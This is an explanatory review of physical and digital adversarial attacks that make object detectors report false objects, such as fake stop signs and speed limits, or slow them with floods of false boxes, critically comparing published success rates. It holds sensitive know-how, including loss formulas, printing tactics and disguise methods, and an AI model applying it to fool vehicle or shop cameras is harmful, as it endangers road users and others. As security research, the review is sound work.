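Comparing box counts exaggerates how much easier creation is than disappearance. Creation needs only one box above the threshold and disappearance needs all 1,805 below it, but most of the boxes are nowhere near the sign and already score close to zero. To make the sign disappear, the attacker mainly has to suppress the boxes that overlap it.

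A sticker on a bare wall has to supply all the evidence for a stop sign, because the detector's box confidence and stop-sign probability may both start close to zero. The surroundings may also count against it, since detectors use context and an office wall is an unlikely place for a stop sign. A disappearance attack instead starts with the detector's strong response to a real sign, and the attacker can compute which parts of the sign matter most and disrupt them.

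Starting from nothing also makes the optimisation harder. Suppose a box on the wall has a confidence of 0.01 and a stop-sign probability of 0.01, for a score of 0.0001. Doubling the confidence adds only 0.0001 to the score, because the confidence is multiplied by the tiny stop-sign probability. If the optimisation uses only the score, this useful change therefore appears to have almost no benefit. In the two-stage version, the same doubling improves the objective by 0.01, a hundred times as much. Using the logarithm of the score would also help, because it turns the product into a sum in which each factor counts separately. Brown and colleagues used a logarithm for their toaster sticker.

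Many attacks avoid this problem by starting from an object that the detector has already found. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection (2022)* reviewed the existing attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label and found that all of them relabelled detected objects, so they could not work on an image with no objects.

Later creation attacks often use a simpler loss. *Adversarial Detection* (Wu, Yunas and colleagues, 2022) maximises the highest product of box confidence and target-class probability across all boxes. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (Na, Lee and colleagues, 2025) minimises 1 minus that product, which is equivalent. Neither loss has stages or a τ to choose, and both directly optimise the score that the detector compares with its threshold.

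Wu and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker who knows the exact image can make a detector report a nonexistent object without much difficulty. They assumed that the attacker had broken into a robot's software and could edit the camera feed. They computed faint changes afresh for each photograph and added them within a square of 64 by 64 pixels, about 2% of the image. In a version of the attack where a false object of any class counted, more than 90% of images had at least one after 30 rounds of optimisation. The first false object took between seven and eight rounds on average. The attack worked poorly with squares of 32 by 32 pixels and failed altogether with squares smaller than 16 by 16.

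A printed sticker has to work in images the attacker has never seen, and it cannot change from frame to frame. Na and colleagues prepared for this much as the 2018 team did. They placed each patch at random, rotated it by up to 45 degrees, varied its size, contrast and brightness, added noise, and penalised rough textures and unprintable colours. In a misclassification attack, they also found it difficult to raise a target class's score from zero past the threshold, so they gave that class double weight in the loss.

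In these misclassification attacks, patches that started with the target product's average colours settled after about 86 passes through the training images, compared with 127 for random colours and 140 for plain grey. All three reached similar success rates of around 25%.

### DPatch and the detector's own training loss

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPATCH*, avoided designing a new loss by using the one that had trained the detector. During training, a detector receives images with labelled boxes, and its loss is high if it misses a labelled object, gets the box or class wrong, or reports something that has no label. For the targeted version of DPatch, the team pasted a small square into each image and supplied a false set of labels. The only object on the list was the patch itself, with the class that the attacker had chosen. They then kept the detector fixed and changed the patch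 to minimise

average over images and positions of L(image with patch; target class, box around the patch)

L is the detector's training loss. The false labels leave out any person or car elsewhere in the image, so reporting one increases the loss. In principle, the best patch makes the detector report the patch and nothing else, which combines a creation attack with a disappearance attack on everything around it.

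Liu and colleagues argued that a patch for detectors needed this approach because, in their example, the toaster sticker had no effect on Faster R-CNN, which still found all the real objects. But Brown and colleagues had not expected their sticker to hide anything from a detector. The example is also weak evidence about creation, because the detectors in the DPatch experiments recognised only 20 kinds of object, and toasters were not among them.

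Liu and colleagues measured success by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects how many real objects a detector finds and how many of its reports are correct. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels with the target class "tv" cut Faster R-CNN's score from 75.1 to about 1. A targeted patch cut YOLO's score from 65.7 to 1.85. The team also made untargeted patches, meant only to disable the detector. They report that these patches reduced both scores to 0, but their figures for the 20 classes average 2.9 for Faster R-CNN and 3.4 for YOLO.

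The choice of target class mattered much more than the size or position of the patch. These are the scores for Faster R-CNN after 200,000 rounds of optimisation:

| Target class | Patch size in pixels | Position | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | – | – | 75.1 |
| Cow | 20 × 20 | fixed | 0.38 |
| Cow | 80 × 80 | fixed | 0.29 |
| Bike | 20 × 20 | fixed | 25.1 |
| Bike | 20 × 20 | random | 25.5 |
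| Boat | 20 × 20 | fixed | 33.5 |

These scores measure how badly the patch disrupted the detection of real objects. They do not give the share of images in which the detector reported the false cow or television, which is what matters in a creation attack. In four example images, Faster R-CNN reported the patch as a television with a probability of at least 0.997. With "bike" as the target, the detector labelled the patch as a bike but could not place the box accurately. Liu and colleagues still counted this as a success because they wanted to disable the detector.

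DPatch's results also could not be reproduced with a printer. A pixel's red, green and blue values must lie between 0 (none) and 1 (full brightness). Lee and Kolter (2019) pointed out in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* that DPatch did not limit its patches to that range. A detector can process a patch with a red value of −3 or 5, but no printer or screen can show it.

Lee and Kolter tested the DPatch method on YOLOv3, a later version of YOLO, with and without limiting pixel values to real colours. The detector's mean average precision was 55.4 with no patch. DPatch reduced it to 9.2 without the limit but only to 39.6 with it, little better than a random image did. The test with the limit also varied the patch's size, angle, position and brightness, so the limit may not account for the whole difference. Under the same conditions, Lee and Kolter's own patch, which maximised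 the training loss for the real objects, reduced the score to 13.8.

In Lee and Kolter's tests, YOLOv3 often reported the valid-colour DPatch with high confidence while still reporting everything else. They suggest that this is because the false labels contain only one object, in one grid cell, and that cell dominates the loss. Once the detector recognises the patch, the loss is already low, so hiding the real objects would reduce it only slightly. The patch therefore fails to disable the detector but succeeds in adding a false object, which suggests that the training loss is a workable basis for a creation attack even with printable colours.

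### Filling an image with false boxes

An attacker who wants to make a detector useless can aim for hundreds of false objects instead of one. *TOG* does this digitally by treating the detector's original output as the correct answer and changing the image to maximise the training loss. The follow-up, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, uses only the part of the loss that concerns whether a box contains an object.

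Non-maximum suppression limits such attacks because it deletes boxes that overlap heavily with a higher-scoring box of the same class. It measures overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes that are each 200 pixels square, with centres 32 pixels apart horizontally, share 33,600 square pixels out of a combined 46,400, an overlap of 72%. With a limit of 50%, the detector deletes the lower-scoring box. If both boxes shrink to 20 pixels square around the same centres, they no longer touch, and the detector keeps both.

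Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, built an attack on this weakness. They tried three losses, all of which push the boxes' scores towards 1. One also penalises the overlap between every pair of boxes, another penalises large boxes and short distances between them, and the simplest penalises only large boxes:

average over boxes of (score − 1)² + (box area ÷ image area)²

The simplest loss was the fastest to run and succeeded most often, so the team used it for the rest of their tests. YOLOv3 reported 812 boxes in total on 100 ordinary photographs, and 286,469 on the altered versions, or nearly 2,900 per image. In the strongest attacks, 99.9% of the reported boxes were false. Neither discarding very small boxes nor using a form of suppression that lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them helped.

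Most of these tests changed pixels all over an image file, but Wang and colleagues also printed posters. They optimised the posters over frames from a video of the scene, randomly varying size, position and angle and penalising colours that a printer can't reproduce. Indoors, the largest poster worked from 0.2 to 1.8 metres away and at horizontal angles of up to 19.5 degrees. The smallest worked from 0.12 to 1.2 metres away. A printed poster can therefore cause many false boxes, but at ranges more relevant to a stockroom camera than to a car.

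Other attacks use false boxes to slow the detector down. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) adds a single faint pattern to every frame of a video. For each box below the detection threshold, its loss adds the gap between the box's score and the threshold. Boxes that pass the threshold add nothing, so the optimisation works on the boxes still below it. The 2018 creation loss likewise stops raising its single box's confidence at 0.2. *Phantom Sponges* also penalises large boxes, to get past suppression, and penalises the pattern for removing real detections, to make the attack harder to notice.

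The slowdown comes from the number of comparisons between boxes. If no boxes overlap, suppression compares every pair, which takes 3,160 comparisons for 80 boxes and about 184 million for 19,200. This growth is roughly proportional to the square of the number of boxes, although Shapira and colleagues call it factorial. On driving images, about 80 boxes normally reached the suppression step. One version of the pattern raised the number to 9,000, and the detector still found 77% of the original objects. A stronger version raised it to 19,200, but the detector found only 18% of them. On video, the stronger pattern cut the detector's speed from about 40 frames per second to 16.

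A pattern made for YOLOv5 had no such effect on YOLOv3 or YOLOv4, but a pattern made on all three versions worked on each of them. These attacks were also digital. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses (2026)*, a survey, cites a physical attack called DetStorm, which increased the number of detected objects by an average of 506% and caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds.

Detectors without non-maximum suppression do not slow down in this way, but they can still report many false objects. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) attacked three of them, YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR. Its loss rewards both the number of boxes above the threshold and the distance between them. In one street scene, an almost invisible change to the image raised the number of objects that YOLO26 reported from 7 to 40.

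The detectors' running time stayed within 1% of normal. The delay appeared in the tracker, a separate program that links detections from one frame to the next. It has to match every new box against the objects it is already following. With a faint pattern that stayed the same in every frame and a common tracker, ByteTrack, detection and tracking together took 1.47 times as long as usual for YOLOv10, 1.18 times for YOLO26 and 1.09 times for RT-DETR. All three still finished each frame within the 33 milliseconds available in real-time video. With changes four times as strong, YOLOv10 and ByteTrack together took 6.9 times as long as usual and missed that deadline in 62% of frames.

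## How reliably do printed stickers work, and from how far away?

In the 2018 experiment, Eykholt and colleagues put up several copies of the sticker at once and filmed them from within 10 feet (3 metres). The stickers made YOLO v2 report stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The share of video frames in which an attack has its intended effect is called the frame success rate.

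The disappearance attacks in the same paper worked more consistently and from further away. In those tests, the camera started 30 feet (9 metres) from a stop sign and recorded until the sign left the picture.

| Attack on YOLO v2 | Setting | Frame success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Creation, several stickers | indoors, within 10 feet | 25% to 79% |
| Disappearance, two stickers on the sign | indoors, from 30 feet | 85.0% (210 of 247) |
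| Disappearance, two stickers on the sign | outdoors, from 30 feet | 63.5% (146 of 230) |
| Disappearance, poster over the whole sign | indoors, from 30 feet | 85.6% (202 of 236) |
| Disappearance, poster over the whole sign | outdoors, from 30 feet | 72.5% (156 of 215) |

Using several copies of the sticker probably raised the success rates for the creation attack. One published frame shows four stickers, all labelled as stop signs, but a frame presumably counted as a success if YOLO v2 reported even one. If four stickers succeeded or failed independently, each would need to work in only 7% of frames to produce the 25% result, and in 32% to produce the 79% result. Identical stickers in the same frame tend to succeed or fail together, so the rate for a single sticker is probably between 7% and 25% in the first case and between 32% and 79% in the second.

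Eykholt and colleagues found that the creation attack was more sensitive than the disappearance attack to the sticker's size, its surroundings and the camera's movement. They thought this was because limited resources had led them to simulate and photograph fewer variations when making the sticker. They did not test this explanation, but it fits how expectation over transformation works. They had also spent much less time on the creation attack than on the disappearance attack, and expected more work to improve it.

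They reported no creation results outdoors or on a second detector. Their disappearance stickers were much less effective against Faster R-CNN, which missed the sign in 58.9% of frames indoors and 18.9% outdoors.

### A pattern within a pattern

A year later, Zhao and colleagues extended the range of creation attacks from 3 metres to 25. The main obstacle was that a poster looks five times as wide from 5 metres as from 25, so a pattern that works at one distance may fail at the other.

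The YOLOv3 detector searches for objects on three grids: a coarse one for large objects, a medium one, and a fine one of 52 by 52 cells for small objects. It reports an object if any of the three finds one. Zhao's team reasoned that the fine grid would be the easiest to fool because it detects objects from few pixels, so their solution was to aim the pattern at that grid from every distance.

The whole poster looks small enough to pass for a small object from far away, but only its centre does from close up. During optimisation, the computer could therefore change colours anywhere on the poster in simulated views where it appeared smaller than a set size, but only in the centre where it appeared larger. This produced a short-range design in the middle of a long-range one. The centre is part of both designs, so each has to work without spoiling the other.

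The team also specified which box the pattern should affect, which the 2018 formula had left open. For each simulated view, the computer worked out which position in the detector's output corresponded to the poster's place in the image. It then minimised

(1 − C) + β · sum over all classes j of (p_j − y_j)²

C is the box confidence at that position, and p_j is the probability of class j there. The target y_j is 1 for "stop sign" and 0 for every other class, and β balances the two parts. Adding the two parts instead of multiplying them avoids the difficulty of starting from a bare wall, where both probabilities are close to zero.

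Zhao and colleagues printed the pattern as a poster 60 cm square and filmed it with phones. On a cloudy day, YOLOv3 reported a stop sign in over 98% of frames from 5 to 10 metres away, even at an angle of 60 degrees. From 10 to 15 metres, the rate stayed above 70% at angles of up to 45 degrees. Head-on, it stayed above 80% out to 25 metres. On a sunny day, the poster worked well from 5 to 15 metres at up to 45 degrees, but its success rate fell rapidly beyond that. According to the team, sunlight makes the print clearer at close range but causes reflections that spoil it from further away.

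They then drove towards the poster from 25 metres away with a phone recording inside the car. In one test the poster stood beside a straight road, and in the other it stood on the corner of a crossroads where the car turned left.

| Attack | Speed | Straight road | Crossroads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | 6 km/h | 63% | 81% |
| Creation | 30 km/h | 76% | 78% |
| Disappearance | 6 km/h | 75% | 64% |
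| Disappearance | 30 km/h | 72% | 60% |

The creation attack averaged about 75% success and the disappearance attack 68%, so a well-developed creation attack did at least as well as the same team's disappearance attack. The individual figures are less certain than they look, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. At 30 km/h, a car covers 25 metres in three seconds, or about 90 frames of ordinary video, but each drive is closer to one trial than to 90. The rise from 63% to 76% on the straight road is therefore poor evidence that the attack works better at higher speed.

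All these results come from the detector that the team had used to make the pattern. When they ran the creation videos through four other detectors, with a detection threshold of 0.5, the results varied widely:

| Detector | Outdoors | Indoors |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 48.2% | 51.8% |
| SSD | 8.4% | 0% |
| R-FCN | 47.4% | 20% |
| Mask R-CNN | 56.2% | 2% |

SSD did not detect real stop signs beyond 15 metres, so the team tested it only on footage from within about 12.5 metres. It still reported the fewest false signs. Mask R-CNN reported the most false signs outdoors, yet the disappearance attack, which tries to hide a real sign, fooled it in only 9% of outdoor frames. Zhao and colleagues suggested that Mask R-CNN is unusually sensitive to stop signs, which makes it more likely to report false ones and less likely to miss real ones.

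That does not explain why the same detector reported a sign in only 2% of indoor frames, but the surroundings may. In the team's disappearance tests, a stop sign was easier to hide indoors than outdoors, and easier without its pole than with it. If the detector associates stop signs with poles and roadsides, it may also be more likely to report a false one there than in a laboratory.

### Why distance affects the two attacks differently

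In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the disappearance attack tended to work better under the conditions where the creation attack worked worse. The disappearance attack succeeded in 89% of frames from 20 to 25 metres, compared with 70% from 10 to 15 metres, and in 83% of frames at an angle of 60 degrees, compared with 60% head-on.

When a sticker is farther away or seen at an angle, the camera captures fewer pixels of its pattern. The features that imitate a stop sign become harder to detect, and a false sign has no others for the model to recognize. When an attacker is trying to hide a real sign, distance also makes the sign itself harder to detect.

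The way researchers count successes widens this difference. When a detector misses a distant sign, the frame counts as a successful disappearance even if the detector would have missed the sign anyway. For creation attacks, a detector's weakness at long range can only lower the count. YOLOv3 found an unaltered stop sign in 93% of frames from 20 to 25 metres head-on, but in 72% at 60 degrees, so up to 28% of frames at that distance and angle could count as disappearances even if the attack had no effect. These ordinary misses explain only part of the effect of angle, because from 5 to 10 metres YOLOv3 found the unaltered sign in every frame at all four angles tested.

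Greater distances and sharper angles do not always help a disappearance attack, because the camera still has to resolve the pattern that hides the object. Distance helps only if the detector stops recognising the object before the camera stops resolving the pattern. Eykholt and colleagues noticed that their attack failed when poor light, long distances or sharp angles left only a sign's shape, general colour and lettering visible, as sometimes happened. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes 24 cm prints that hide people from detectors. At distances of 0.5 to 1.5 metres, the prints worked most consistently from straight ahead and less well at 30 degrees to either side.

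### Speed limits by day and by night

A creation attack does not always work better at closer range. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, started with random colours and optimised a print that a YOLOv5 detector trained on 50 kinds of traffic sign would report as a 5 km/h speed-limit sign. To imitate a camera in a moving car, they added simulated blur and low resolution to the usual changes of size, angle and lighting. They then filmed the printed sign from up to 30 metres away, at angles of up to 60 degrees, in sun, under cloud and at night.

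In daylight, the false sign worked well at 10 to 15 metres and almost never beyond 25. At night, it worked best at 10 to 20 metres but rarely within 10, which the team attributed to reflected light. On a sunny day, with the sign 1.5 metres above the ground, YOLOv5 reported the speed limit in only 60% of frames from the last 10 metres. Raising the sign to 5.5 metres increased this to 100%, but reduced the success rate at 15 to 20 metres by 25%.

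The team also tested disappearance and two kinds of misclassification, one meant to make the detector report any wrong sign and the other a 60 km/h limit. They filmed all four attacks from a car travelling at 20 to 30 km/h on a sunny day. They also ran other videos through four detectors they had not used to make the patterns.

| Attack | Driving test, YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD | RetinaNet | CenterNet |
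|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | 60.5% | 54.7% | 28.2% | 11.9% | 19.7% |
| Disappearance | 96.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% | 71.0% | 97.6% |
| Misclassification as any other sign | 90.5% | 99.8% | 100% | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| Misclassification as a chosen sign | 92.9% | 58.6% | 46.4% | 2.0% | 0% |

Creation attacks succeeded much less often than the other attacks, unlike in Zhao's driving tests. The misclassification rates are somewhat inflated because they exclude frames in which the detector did not recognise the original sign, while the creation and disappearance rates include every frame.

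Jia and colleagues argued that removing an object's features is much easier than imitating another's, so printing and filming do more damage to attacks that have to imitate. The transfer results support this, because misclassification as any other sign transferred much better than misclassification as a chosen sign, even though both started with a real sign that the detector could find. Creation also has to imitate a particular object, and its difficulty seems to come largely from this, as well as from having to make the detector report a new box. The team also pointed out that RetinaNet and CenterNet are poor at detecting small objects. That weakness would make creation less successful at long range, however good the pattern is.

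The researchers also drove a new 2021 car past altered 40 km/h signs. The car could recognize only speed limit signs, and it displayed the limit on a screen after passing each one. The screen failed to show the correct limit for signs with the disappearance and misclassification patterns. The researchers did not test the false 5 km/h sign on the car, so this often-cited test is not evidence that creation attacks work on a car.

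### A thousand photographs by volunteers

In the road tests, the researchers chose where to put their patterns and how to film them, but in *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019), 20 volunteers made those choices. They photographed 60 printed patterns with phones in public places, indoors and outdoors, and the team published the 1,011 photographs as a dataset for studying attacks and defences. Each pattern was 10 inches (25 cm) across and was optimised to make one of three detectors report one of ten things, including an apple, a cat, a suitcase and a person.

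A detection counted if its confidence was above 0.3 and its box overlapped the pattern's box by at least 10%. The team ignored boxes more than twice the size of the pattern's, so that a bench under the print would not count as a false object. They applied the same rules to a digital test in which they pasted the patterns into ordinary photographs. These are the white-box results:

| Detector | Intended object, pasted digitally | Intended object, printed | Any object, printed |
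|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 29% |

Even the detector easiest to fool reported the intended object in only about one in six photographs of the printed patterns. Detectors more often reported a false object of some kind, whether or not it was the intended one. They often labelled the prints as kites, which Braunegg and colleagues attributed to their bright colours, and sometimes labelled round prints as doughnuts or frisbees. An ordinary colourful print might cause some of the same mistakes, but the dataset has no photographs of ordinary prints for comparison.

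The fall from 50% to 17% looks like damage done by the printer and the camera, but the team's figures by size point to another cause. These are the results for the Faster R-CNN patterns:

| Share of the image that the pattern covered | Intended object, pasted digitally | Intended object, printed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 7% of 100 images | 15% of 333 photographs |
| 10% to 20% | 64% of 120 images | 9 of 9 photographs |
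| Over 20% | 83% of 80 images | 2 of 2 photographs |

At each size, the printed patterns did at least as well as the digital ones. The overall rate fell because nearly all the photographs belong in the first row, with the typical print covering about 2% of the picture. With the same mix of sizes as the photographs, the digital images would have succeeded about 9% of the time on Faster R-CNN, 6% on SSD and 8% on RetinaNet. The printed patterns succeeded 17%, 6% and 3% of the time. Most of the gap is therefore due to the patterns' small size in the photographs, and an attacker could reduce it with a larger print.

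Viewing angle had a smaller effect. Faster R-CNN reported the intended object in 21% of photographs taken from nearly straight ahead, in 16% of those taken at moderate angles, and in none of the nine taken at more than 45 degrees. The team had not simulated slanted views when they made the patterns.

Patterns sometimes worked better on a model other than the one they were made for. Patterns made for SSD caused Faster R-CNN to report the intended object in 14% of photographs, compared with 6% for SSD itself. Patterns made for RetinaNet, however, worked on Faster R-CNN in only 1% of photographs.

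Braunegg and colleagues found similar trends in their digital and printed results, and concluded that an attacker could develop a pattern on a computer with some confidence that it would work in print. But the best digital design may not be the best printed one. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) found that patches laid around a car hid it best in digital tests, while a patch on its roof worked best in physical tests.

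### Measurements on newer detectors

The most detailed recent figures come from Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They used an AI image generator to produce patterns that look like graffiti or logos, and optimised them to make YOLOv5 report a stop sign or a 5 km/h limit. Some of their designs keep a stop sign's shape and colour and change only the lettering, which probably gives a detector more recognisable features than an abstract print does.

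The patterns were printed as 60 cm posters and filmed with a camera set up like those in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system. The table shows how often several detectors reported the false stop sign on a sunny day with the camera straight ahead. DETR is a detector built on a transformer, the type of network used in language models.

| Distance | YOLOv5 (white-box) | YOLOv4 | YOLOv11 | Faster R-CNN | DETR |
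|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5–10 m | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 80% | 93% | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| 15–20 m | 99% | 44% | 87% | 100% | 96% |
| 20–25 m | 97% | 32% | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| 25–30 m | 81% | 17% | 62% | 100% | 97% |

Within 10 metres, the poster worked almost every time on all five detectors. Beyond that, the results depended on the detector. YOLOv4 mostly stopped reporting the sign, perhaps because, as Ma and colleagues suggest, it is worse at detecting small objects. Faster R-CNN reported it in every frame out to 30 metres. The effect therefore doesn't always fade with distance as it did in the earlier studies. How much it fades depends on how well the detector finds small objects as well as on the pattern.

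But a video of one scene cannot give a general success rate. When the team pasted their stop-sign pattern into 1,000 scenes with random backgrounds, sizes and small rotations, DETR reported the false sign in only 42% of them, compared with 99% of the video frames. In the same kind of test, Zhao's nested pattern had a 98.6% success rate on YOLOv3, but its rate on other detectors was mostly below 5%.

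The effect of lighting also differs from study to study. Ma and colleagues' false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sun, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night, while their false speed limit stayed above 96% in all three conditions. Jia's false speed limit worked best at night, and Zhao's stop sign worked from further away under cloud than in sun. Poster material, camera and pattern all varied between these tests, so the results do not show that any one kind of light favours the attacker.

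The attacker's choice of object also matters. Na and colleagues built a mock unmanned shop with cameras on its shelves and tested printed patches for creation, disappearance and misclassification attacks. The attacks could work with various patch sizes, angles and lighting, but some product classes were harder to attack than others.

### Percentages that measure different things

The creation results vary so much partly because the studies measured different things.

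| Source | Print | Distance | Detection threshold | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | several stickers | up to 3 m | 0.1 | a frame with a stop sign reported |
| Zhao and colleagues | 60 cm poster | up to 25 m | 0.5 in the transfer tests | a frame in which the attack fools the detector |
| Jia and colleagues | print made to traffic-sign specifications | up to 30 m | 0.25, stated for disappearance | a frame with the chosen sign reported |
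| Braunegg and colleagues | 25 cm print | chosen by volunteers | 0.3 | a photograph with the chosen object reported on the print |
| Ma and colleagues | 60 cm poster | up to 30 m | each detector's default | a frame with the chosen sign reported |

The low threshold in the 2018 tests favoured the attacker. Print size also matters when comparing distances. A 25 cm print seen from about 4 metres looks as wide as a 60 cm poster seen from 10, so the volunteers' photographs were in effect taken from further away than the distances alone suggest.

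The distance at which a video starts can affect the measured success rate as much as the pattern does. YOLOv4 reported Ma and colleagues' false stop sign in an average of 64% of frames over the full 30 metres, but the average would have been 100% if they had filmed only the last 10 metres. The 2018 videos covered only the last 3 metres, where creation attacks would normally work best, yet success rates were still as low as 25%.

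The studies also chose their patterns differently. Braunegg and colleagues counted all 60 of theirs, including the failures, while the road tests concentrated on a few posters. An attacker can discard designs that fail, so the road tests may better indicate what a determined attacker could achieve, while the volunteers' photographs may better indicate how a typical pattern performs.

A frame success rate does not show when the successes occurred. A rate of 60% could come from an unbroken run of detections as the camera gets close, or from detections that come and go throughout the approach. Zhao and colleagues also calculated success over the best 100 consecutive frames, about 3.3 seconds of video. This measure is more relevant to a car that waits for several detections before it acts, although choosing the best stretch favours the attacker.

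## How innocuous can these patterns look to people?

An innocuous sticker for a creation attack has to make a detector report an object, such as a stop sign, without making people see that object or become suspicious. This is possible only to the extent that the detector and people rely on different features.

Patterns optimised pixel by pixel rarely look like stop signs to people, but they are easy to notice. According to *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), a paper on attacks on traffic sign recognition, most physical patterns attract attention with bright colours or intricate designs.

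A print can be innocuous in three ways. People may not notice it. They may dismiss it as decoration, such as graffiti or an advertisement. Or they may look straight at it without recognising the object that the model reports. An abstract poster on a motorway bridge, for example, might not look like a stop sign to people but could still prompt someone to call the police. Eykholt and colleagues wanted people to ignore their 2018 stickers, which would have to be innocuous in either of the first two ways, but they did not test this on anyone. Zhao and colleagues disguised only their disappearance patterns.

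### Stop signs that say "hello"

Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, found a way to make disguised signs without any optimisation. They used diffusion models, image generators that start with random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a written prompt. Their prompts asked for a stop sign but changed one or more of the features people use to identify one: shape ("square stop sign"), colour ("blue stop sign"), text (a stop sign with "hello" on it) and surface pattern (a stop sign with checkerboard paint).

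The team used each of three generators to make 50 stop sign images for each of 16 combinations of these features. They also made images of fire hydrants and horses. The dataset later grew to 45,820 images of 15 kinds of object. With a detection threshold of 0.5, five detectors still reported a stop sign in most images that had one feature wrong.

To find out what people saw, Sato and colleagues recruited 82 English speakers in the United States and asked them whether each image contained a stop sign. These are the results for DeepFloyd IF, the generator whose images fooled the detectors most often:

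| Image | Detectors reporting a stop sign (average of five) | YOLOv5 alone | People answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a real stop sign | – | – | 65% |
| Generated, nothing changed | 98% | 88% | 56% |
| Shape changed | 66% | 52% | 19% |
| Colour changed | 88% | 58% | 11% |
| Text changed | 88% | 78% | 7% |
| Pattern changed | 82% | 64% | 25% |
| All four changed | 32% | 0% | 8% |

Changing the text helped the attacker most, because people relied heavily on the text to recognize stop signs, while detectors hardly used it. The team described these images as stealthy to 93% of people, but that figure is too high, because a "no" did not always mean that the person saw nothing like a stop sign. Even when shown photographs of real stop signs, people identified one in only 65% of their answers.

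The wording of the question may explain this. According to Ma and colleagues, who reused it, the question asked whether there was a "real" stop sign in the image. Someone shown a generated red octagon that reads "hello" could answer no because the sign is obviously fake. The study therefore shows that people did not mistake the images for real stop signs, but the images may still have reminded them of one. The two headline figures also come from different samples. The 88% covers all 50 images, while participants saw three per prompt, chosen from those that had fooled at least one detector.

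A sign with only its text changed can still be a red octagon. Participants could study the picture, but a driver who glimpses the sign may brake before reading it. Changing all four features avoids that problem but makes the attack much less effective. The average detection rate fell to 32%, and YOLOv5 detected none of the images.

Which feature to change depends on the object. With DeepFloyd IF, 1% of people and 52% of detectors still reported a fire hydrant when its shape was changed, compared with 31% of people and 88% of detectors when its colour was changed. For horses, changing the shape produced the widest gap, with 7% of people and 90% of detectors still reporting a horse.

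Sato and colleagues attributed the effect to "non-robust" features, details that help a model predict a label but mean nothing to people. To test this, they trained one classifier on ordinary photographs and another on versions processed to remove such details. Each recognised 93% of the ordinary generated stop signs. With all four features changed, the first still labelled 78% of images as stop signs, and the second labelled 61%. The difference supports the explanation, but the 61% suggests that something else matters too.

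The detectors may have labelled a blue square sign as a stop sign because no other label they had learned was closer. They were trained on COCO, a collection of photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object, and the stop sign is the only road sign among them. Testing the detectors on photographs of ordinary blue or square signs would help to separate the two explanations.

The team tested whether the generators and the models share quirks learned from the same training photographs. They split small datasets in half and trained generators and classifiers on each half. Classifiers recognised the generated images about equally well whichever half the generator had learned from, so shared training data is probably not the main cause.

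### The prints that fooled a Tesla

Sato and colleagues also printed 11 images on ordinary paper, taped the sheets together and showed them to the windscreen cameras of a Tesla Model 3. The car's display showed a stop sign for eight of them, though the prints worked less reliably at other distances. The team had chosen images that scored well on ordinary detectors, particularly YOLOv5, but had not optimised them for the car. With only 11 prints, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 39% and 94%.

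According to the supplement by Sato and colleagues, the prompts for the successful prints included a blue square sign with "hello" and a checkerboard on it, and a red pentagon with a ghost and the word "halloween". Two other prints came from a Google generator given only the prompt "stop sign", but they did not look like stop signs.

Nobody in the human study judged any of the eight prints that fooled the Tesla. Participants saw generated images only from DeepFloyd IF and an older system called BigSleep, while the eight prints came from four other generators. The team showed the Tesla one DeepFloyd IF print, which did not fool it. So neither the car test nor the human study shows that a single print can both fool the car and go unrecognised by people.

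### The same print in a real street

Sato and colleagues first tested the generated images by themselves. In *MAGIC*, Xing, Chung and colleagues (2024) pasted images from the same dataset at random positions into six street photographs taken from cars. With the text changed, three detectors reported a stop sign in an average of 40% to 50% of cases, depending on the scene. With all four features changed, the rate was 5% to 10%.

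The detector's confidence varied widely with position for small prints and less for large ones. It also depended on the scene. YOLOv5 reported one print as a stop sign with 0.80 confidence in one street but missed it in another, although the print's size and position in the image were the same.

Placement also affects how innocuous a print looks. Xing and colleagues pasted prints at the same image position in three scenes. The prints looked like advertising boards in the first, hung in the sky in the second, and sat awkwardly on the front of a building in the third. A picture of the print alone is therefore not enough to judge whether people would ignore it.

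MAGIC addresses this with three language models. One writes a prompt for an image generator, another chooses the position and size of the resulting image, and a third suggests changes if the detector reports nothing or the placement looks wrong. Its average success rate was between 79% and 91% in the six scenes. Some of this improvement comes from repeatedly revising a print until the target detector reports the object.

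MAGIC aims for prints that pass as decoration, and its instructions to the first model call for something that people would see as abstract art. Another language model, told to imagine itself as a human observer, scored how natural each placement looked. This score can help identify implausible placements, such as a poster floating in the sky, but it is weak evidence of what pedestrians would think.

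### How DiffSign searches for a disguise

The posters that Ma and colleagues filmed from up to 30 metres away came from DiffSign, a method that adds optimisation to Sato's approach. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture, and different noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. DiffSign leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the starting noise, together with the numbers that represent an empty prompt. This largely limits it to pictures the generator could draw, whereas optimising pixels directly can produce any pattern. The limit helps keep the result looking like graffiti or a cartoon.

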